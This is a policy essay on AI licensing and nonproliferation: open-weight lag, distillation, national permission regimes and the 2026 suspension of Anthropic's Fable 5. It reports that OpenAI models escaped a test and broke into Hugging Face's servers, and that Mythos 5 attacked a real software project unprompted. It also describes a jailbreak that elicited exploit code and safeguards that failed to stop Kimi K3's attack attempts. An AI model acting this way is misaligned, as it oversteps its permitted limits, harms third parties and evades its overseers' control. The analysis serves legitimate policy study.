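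Pilz and colleagues explain why leaders can stay ahead even if everyone gets the same savings. Cheaper training has an "access effect", which lets more groups reach a given performance, and a "performance effect", which lets each group do more with the same budget. Leaders have larger budgets, so they reach new capabilities while others reproduce the old ones. Their advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have been able to read more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly since the early 2000s, for example, so a bigger budget now gives little advantage. If an AI model only has to be good enough to help with one step of making a weapon, a government has little reason to be reassured that the leaders have better models.

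### The price of using a model

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is the wrong value for g because it measures what users pay to run a model, whereas a group that cannot get hold of a model has to pay to train one.

The cost of training a model and the cost of using it can move in opposite directions. Developers often spend more on training a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, because it will be cheaper to run. This is one reason why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that prices for use fall 9- to 900-fold a year, far above its estimates for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models but attributes only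 about a factor of 3 to better algorithms. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

Once someone publishes a model's weights, however, a group that could never afford to train the model only has to pay to run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of an attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some open-weight models run on an ordinary gaming computer, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best of these were a year or less behind the frontier.

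### How far behind open-weight models are

The time until a rich developer publishes an equivalent model therefore matters as much as the time until a poor one can train one. Epoch AI measures this by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, or six months if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2023 to 2025, was three months.

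These figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Developers of open-weight models seem to train harder for public benchmarks, and companies with closed models sometimes don't release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months where the questions are public but 8–10 months where they are private. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. The private results could exaggerate the lag a little, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse.

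The lag also depends on the capability. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier overall. For cyberattacks, AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at 6–7 months. Most of the estimates for 2026 are between four and ten months.

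This is faster than falling costs alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148 on the capabilities index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with perhaps 11 times as much computing, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Even if the computing needed fell 10-fold every year, an 11-fold saving would take just over a year. Moonshot may have been unusually efficient or learned from its competitors' models, or the benchmarks may overstate its model's abilities.

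### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Fable 5 had come out only in June, and the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw it for part of that month.

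On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, but lower than Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Kimi K3 was much further behind the best models at cyberattacks than at building websites, where it trailed by weeks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But K3 did complete the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

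On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours. Moonshot had not responded when *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park 2026) reported the claim.

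The accusation has some support. Anthropic had already said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor cyber results also fit the allegation, but they fit other explanations equally well, such as a shortage of computing power or a decision to concentrate on coding and office work. Moonshot also had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few weeks in total before K3 came out.

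That would not rule out distillation, because it does not need much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax, another of the accused companies, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The company still has to do much of the later training itself, and very small models can't hold all of a large model's knowledge.

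People who follow the industry disagree about how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

If distillation does matter, the lag depends partly on the leading companies' decisions about whom to serve. If it cuts the necessary computing by a factor of 5, preventing it would lengthen the delay by about eight months with costs falling 10-fold a year, or by a year and a half with costs falling 3-fold. So a rule on who may use a new model in its first months might slow competitors more than requiring a licence to train one. Stout would leave this to the companies that sell access, because they can see suspicious accounts and payments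 long before a regulator could.

Competitors can also catch up without distillation, and they can learn a lot from knowing that something is possible. Other laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

### From a few years to a few months

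By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had shortened their estimate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities was "at most a few months, not years". They argued that if nonproliferation could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, governments should urgently use that time to prepare for it.

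"A few months" fairly describes the lower estimates, but they apply when developers can freely publish their weights. The delay could be longer under a policy that prevented this. The same groups, with $1 million, would have to wait 1.7 to 3.6 years to train a $50 million model themselves, depending on whether costs fall 10-fold or 3-fold a year. Today they can download something similar after four to ten months. If every country banned open-weight models of that capability and enforced the ban, these groups would have to wait roughly one to three years longer than they do now, which is close to the original 2023 estimate.

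An American licence would achieve much less on its own. CAISI thought that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and an American agency cannot refuse Z.ai permission to publish in China. Such a licence would do little to delay the capability's spread unless it also made distillation harder. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the delay would be months if they mean a licence in one country. They understate what a worldwide ban could do, although it would need the sweeping restrictions on access that they warn about.

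### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Preparing became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues had recommended that leading developers use this period to test for dangerous capabilities, share what they found with governments, and build defences with their better models.

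A six-month delay is valuable if defenders can fix the problem in five months, but much less so if they need three years. Software companies can fix a flaw in weeks, but they have to find it first, and then their customers have to install the update. Early evidence on whether defenders can keep up is not encouraging. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), a critical review of the project's public ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

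A security fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Delaying open-weight models would postpone this problem, but the lasting remedy is to deliver updates faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest mainly in resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For cyberattacks, they suggest paying researchers to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as those of technology companies. For biological weapons, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Much of this would help even if the threat came from an unlicensed model or involved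 no model. A nonproliferation policy, by contrast, depends on a single barrier, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it.

Some critics of licensing point to a precedent in computer security, where automated tools that anyone could download have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Defenders benefited because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A ban on open-weight models would take such tools away from defenders too.

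The precedent is less reassuring for organisations without security teams. A critic of open release quoted in the same article says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many such organisations are poorly defended. They also admit that the US government has done little to improve resilience, which needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This seriously weakens their case, because a policy that depends on the government becoming more competent may not be available in time.

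Biology may be harder still. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers could have such an advantage in biotechnology that even much better models would not offset it. Safeguards on the models may not help much either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models, and anyone with the weights can try to remove its safeguards. For a capability like this, an extra year or two could help a lot, especially if governments used the time to make DNA screening compulsory.

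Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well, and they regard a voluntary testing scheme as a fairly mild intervention. But they warn that if governments restrict models and neglect everything else, the damage "will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks".

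## Governments that have required permission to release a model

Since 2023, India, China and the United States have each required developers to seek some form of permission before releasing a model or sending it abroad. India used an advisory, China a filing requirement, and the United States its export controls. None passed the kind of licensing law that Altman or Microsoft proposed. How much each government could achieve depended heavily on the legal authority behind its requirement.

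### India's two-week rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable, and to label the output as possibly wrong. A few days earlier, ministers had objected to an answer that Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

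The advisory did not explain how to apply or what would make a model reliable enough. Every language model makes mistakes, so the advisory, read literally, covered all of them. Within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission, though the text made no such distinction. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that still required labels but no longer required permission.

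The legal basis was also weak, because the ministry relied on India's Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules on how platforms must handle unlawful content, and neither sets up a procedure for approving AI models. Two weeks is too short to test enforcement, but the episode fits the Stanford group's warning about criteria, since whom the rule covered became a problem before anyone could argue about whether a model had passed.

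### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Anyone offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open the service to everyone, so the requirement works as a licence even though it is called a filing. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after it got approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

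Unlike India, China set numerical standards. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The developer draws 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. It must also answer nearly all of a set of sensitive but legitimate questions, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

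China has shown that a government can run an approval scheme for hundreds of general-purpose AI services, which the Stanford authors doubted an American agency could do. The scheme is easier to run because it tests mainly for forbidden content, which an examiner can recognise by reading the answer. The forbidden content prominently includes political offences such as inciting subversion, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy. A 90% pass rate would give little assurance about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a single useful answer could be enough.

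The Measures are also much narrower than the development licences in some American proposals. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company only researches or uses internally.

### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and made exceptions for many companies based in allied countries. A developer could still release a model in the United States without permission, and foreign customers could still use it over the internet.

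On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the licence requirement for weights was never tested in practice. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result more cautiously as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

The rule matters mostly because of what Commerce did without it a year later. The rule had a published threshold that applied to every developer, and it would have added a category for model weights to the government's list of controlled items. When officials wanted to stop a particular model in June 2026, the list had no such category.

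### The order of 2 June 2026

The immediate background was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in April had shown a large jump in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works roughly as follows:

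1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
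4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30-day review ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. Many accounts describe it as a 30-day review before public release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

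If officials find something alarming, the order gives them no power to block the model's release and does not require the developer to fix the problem. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section as authority for a licence. Another section preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore demand an export licence without contradicting the text, though this looked odd after the President had promised a voluntary scheme.

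The voluntary part includes an NSA assessment that developers cannot opt out of, and the agency need not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a company could neither see nor contest the benchmark used to give it the label. The label alone does not oblige the company to do anything, though, and the company can still decline to hand over the model.

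The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, concluded that the order stopped short of formal licensing. It identified possible gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find problems. It also warned that storing sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could attract attackers.

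### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use for hacking and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The letter threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check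 its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that evening. The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the method, which led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

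Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them without any jailbreak. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anthropic thought that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that a government that recalled models over a narrow jailbreak would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments".

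Anthropic's argument is the Stanford group's point about marginal risk. If older models can write the same exploit, withdrawing the newest one protects nobody from it. Anthropic has a product to sell and ran the comparisons itself, but the government could easily repeat them. A better argument for the directive is that one successful jailbreak might lead to others that unlock the model's stronger abilities. Anthropic said that testers had not found a jailbreak of that kind, and the government did not publish evidence of one.

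Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, is responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the company improved them. Other officials may have had evidence to the contrary, but outsiders cannot check.

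### How the models came back

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department what it would take to lift the restriction. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked who would decide, whether officials had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to stop. A licensing statute would normally settle most of these questions in advance.

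Anthropic and the government negotiated. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

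Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the interim the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and found that it blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

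Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). So the government had refused, negotiated and approved within 18 days, without publishing a standard for any of these decisions. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a standard that scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily people can find it.

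The approval also covered only the problem that had prompted the letter. The new classifier makes it harder for users to trick Fable 5 into helping them hack. But better protection against jailbreaks would not have revealed the tendency that led Mythos 5 to attack a real software project on its own initiative during the UK institute's July test. A licensing agency that examined only the latest complaint would probably miss that tendency too.

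### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government could move so fast because such letters, as Kessler told the House committee, do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application can require.

The letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every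 foreign person in the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a more basic difficulty, which is whether a customer who types a question and reads the answer has received an export at all. Under American law, an engineer who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague in California has exported it to the colleague's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never sees its weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology.

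The government could reply that access is enough to copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay calls this argument weak. People can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not count showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. The argument may be stronger than the essay suggests, because developers now use distillation routinely. But the House voted in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, and Congress would hardly need to add that power if the Commerce Department already had it.

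Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. That might cover instructions for building a weapon. The argument fits the June letter poorly, because the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded Commerce's powers. A week later the government lifted the restriction, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the government keeps a power that no judge has ruled on, and companies have to plan around it. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

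### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

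OpenAI agreed, and the next day it gave around 20 companies a preview of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the government was approving access one customer at a time. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the launch followed the next day.

Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version, was below its own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

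The government made a request of OpenAI, with no order or licence requirement behind it. OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, and legally it probably was. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had taken a competitor's best products off the market in one evening, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. It might have released the model in stages anyway, since it also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for caution. The full launch was delayed by 13 days, far less time than a drug review takes.

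### A framework that only some companies have seen

The framework required by the June order was ready by the start of August. On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and said they did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

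Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. The framework will probably exclude companies with less advanced models.

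Open-weight models are exempt for now, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The scheme therefore doesn't cover the models that a government can least control after release. The exemption makes the scheme easier to run, because the remaining developers are few, well known and mostly American.

Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story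 summarised by Gizmodo.

In September several federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who had seen it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release it.

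### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licence, even though no single step creates one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute likewise told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The administration calls its approach voluntary collaboration, and the Congressional Research Service's reading of the order supports that description, though only for the order itself.

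The disagreement is easier to settle one measure at a time:

| Measure | Did developers have to wait? | Published standard | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's advisory, March 2024 | Yes, until its replacement two weeks later | None | Advisory under rules for online platforms |
| China's filing system, since August 2023 | Yes, in practice | Pass rates on test questions | Binding regulation |
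| US rule on weights, January 2025 | Only to export closed weights, and the rule never took full effect | 10^26 operations | Export control regulation |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | None, as the benchmark is classified | No new power over developers |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, before giving foreign nationals access | None | Export control letter to one company |
| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes, in practice | None | None |

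For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary sense, because it would have broken the law by letting a foreigner use Fable 5 without the government's permission. The executive order created no such duty, and OpenAI would not have broken any known rule by launching GPT-5.6 on schedule.

Still, a company that expects a letter if it refuses a request may behave much as it would under a licensing law. It has the incentive Carpenter and Ezell describe, to stay on good terms with officials who will review its next model. The main difference from drug approval is that a drug company can read the rules and appeal. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the two leading American developers that summer. The term less clearly describes the whole industry, since smaller companies and developers of open-weight models could release what they liked.

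### Unclear standards and extraordinary powers

The framework apparently leaves "national security risk" undefined, as Guha and colleagues might have expected in 2023. Gizmodo describes a fight within the White House over who should review the most powerful models, much like the turf wars the researchers predicted. Officials finished the framework in about two months, sooner than the researchers had expected, but partly by leaving the hardest definitions open.

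Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about "extraordinary powers" came true in a way they had not described. They were thinking of the surveillance a government would need to find developers who hide. The government needed no surveillance to stop Anthropic, because Anthropic had announced its models and ran them on computers the company could switch off. Instead, the government used the law in an extraordinary way. It removed a product from every country in the world by sending one company a secret letter based on a novel reading of export rules.

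The episode is strong evidence that the US government can quickly stop a known American company that keeps control of its model's weights. The difficulty of enforcement against such companies is no longer a serious objection to licensing. The episode did not test whether a government can stop a developer who never applies for a license. Kimi K3 came out in China about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and its developer did not need US approval. A letter like the one to Anthropic also could not have undone the release of an open-weight model, American or Chinese.

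### What a statute could fix

On the night it switched off its models, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner similarly wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government must disclose what it has done and the company can go to court. Congress might also get the power to overturn the decision. On this view, the problems of 2026 came from improvisation and are weak evidence of how a proper licensing law would work.

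Existing American law supports this view to some extent. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the basic rules for federal agencies, defines a licence to include any "form of permission". Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must normally tell the holder in writing what is wrong and give it a chance to comply, though the agency can skip this step when public safety requires it. But Congress exempted most export control decisions from these rules, and from the Act's usual provisions for judicial review, so that the government could act quickly and secretly in foreign affairs. By using export law, Commerce avoided the protections a licence holder would usually have. A licensing statute could restore them by leaving out that exemption.

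A law that plainly authorised an agency to license frontier models would also be easier to defend in court. Since 2024, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Commerce Department's theory that a chatbot's answer is an export looks vulnerable on both counts.

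The First Amendment's protection of free speech would limit what Congress could authorise. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the state's film censorship scheme because it did not require the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove the case there. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the court rejected an ordinance that gave a mayor no clear standards for refusing newspaper rack permits.

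The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government used to control as a munition, but it is uncertain how far they apply to AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. It withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognised that code also performs functions, which the government may have reasons to regulate. Published weights resemble source code in some ways, although no human can read them. Legion LegalTech has argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which a US statute shields from some trade restrictions.

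A licence that depends on whether a model can break into computer networks would probably be easier to defend than one that depends on what the model says about politics. An American court would be very unlikely to uphold a licence based on China's test questions. Conner worries that a president could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release, or give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other. Published criteria would make such abuses harder to hide. They would also help developers avoid Anthropic's problem of learning, three days after releasing a model, that it was unacceptable.

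A statute can order an agency to publish criteria, but it cannot supply a good measure of catastrophic risk. Some of the best tests may have to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them, though a judge could examine classified evidence in private. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

Deadlines may matter as much as criteria. Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit 11 days after the June letter, and the government lifted the restriction a week later. Even a fast court would struggle to decide a technical case in that time, and a developer can lose most of a new model's lead over its competitors if it is delayed by a few months. A statute could make an emergency suspension expire after a few weeks unless the agency convinced a judge to extend it. The agency would then need its evidence ready early, which would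 be difficult without good tests and enough staff to run them.

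## Whether licensing would distract from existing harms

The objection that even a well-drafted licensing statute could target the wrong problem combines two arguments. The first is regulatory mismatch, which depends on what models can do. The second is that debating remote dangers might distract legislators, leaving them less time for the harms AI is already causing. Whether this happens depends on how legislators and voters behave.

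### The Wikipedia comparison

The main example of mismatch was biological weapons. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia contained pointers similar to those chatbots had given the MIT students on three topics: roughly, which viruses are dangerous, how someone might obtain one and how they might get materials.

The comparison with Wikipedia leaves out troubleshooting, which the students reported the chatbots could also help with. Wikipedia can outline a procedure, but a reader whose experiment has failed can't ask it why. So even in 2023, Wikipedia was closer to the chatbots in general knowledge than in practical help.

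Guha and colleagues thought the better remedies might lie outside AI law. They suggested that if open models were more likely to multiply in 2025 than laboratories able to make pathogens or suppliers of the raw materials, it might be more effective to control the laboratories and suppliers. Open models clearly did multiply more. Making biological weapons is already illegal, so governments could investigate suppliers outside the industry group that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and audit contractors that handle pathogens. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also suggested that governments ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in such controls.

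The Stanford group also recalled a scare from 2010, when the geneticist Craig Venter announced the first life form "out of a computer" and Congress held a hearing amid fears that amateurs would build pathogens at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The episode is a useful warning about headlines, but it is weak evidence about whether a later alarm is false.

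Guha and colleagues conceded that biological risks could conceivably justify some restrictions on future versions of the most advanced models.

### What later trials found

A 2024 trial by Mouton and colleagues found no significant "uplift", meaning help from a model beyond what other resources give, for planning a biological attack. This was consistent with the Stanford argument.

The models of 2025 were much better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little biology experience to solve hard problems at a computer. Participants were about four times as accurate with chatbots as with the internet alone (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with chatbots beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Almost 90%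 of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

People in the internet-only condition could read Wikipedia, so this is close to a direct test of the Stanford comparison. The comparison no longer holds for written problems.

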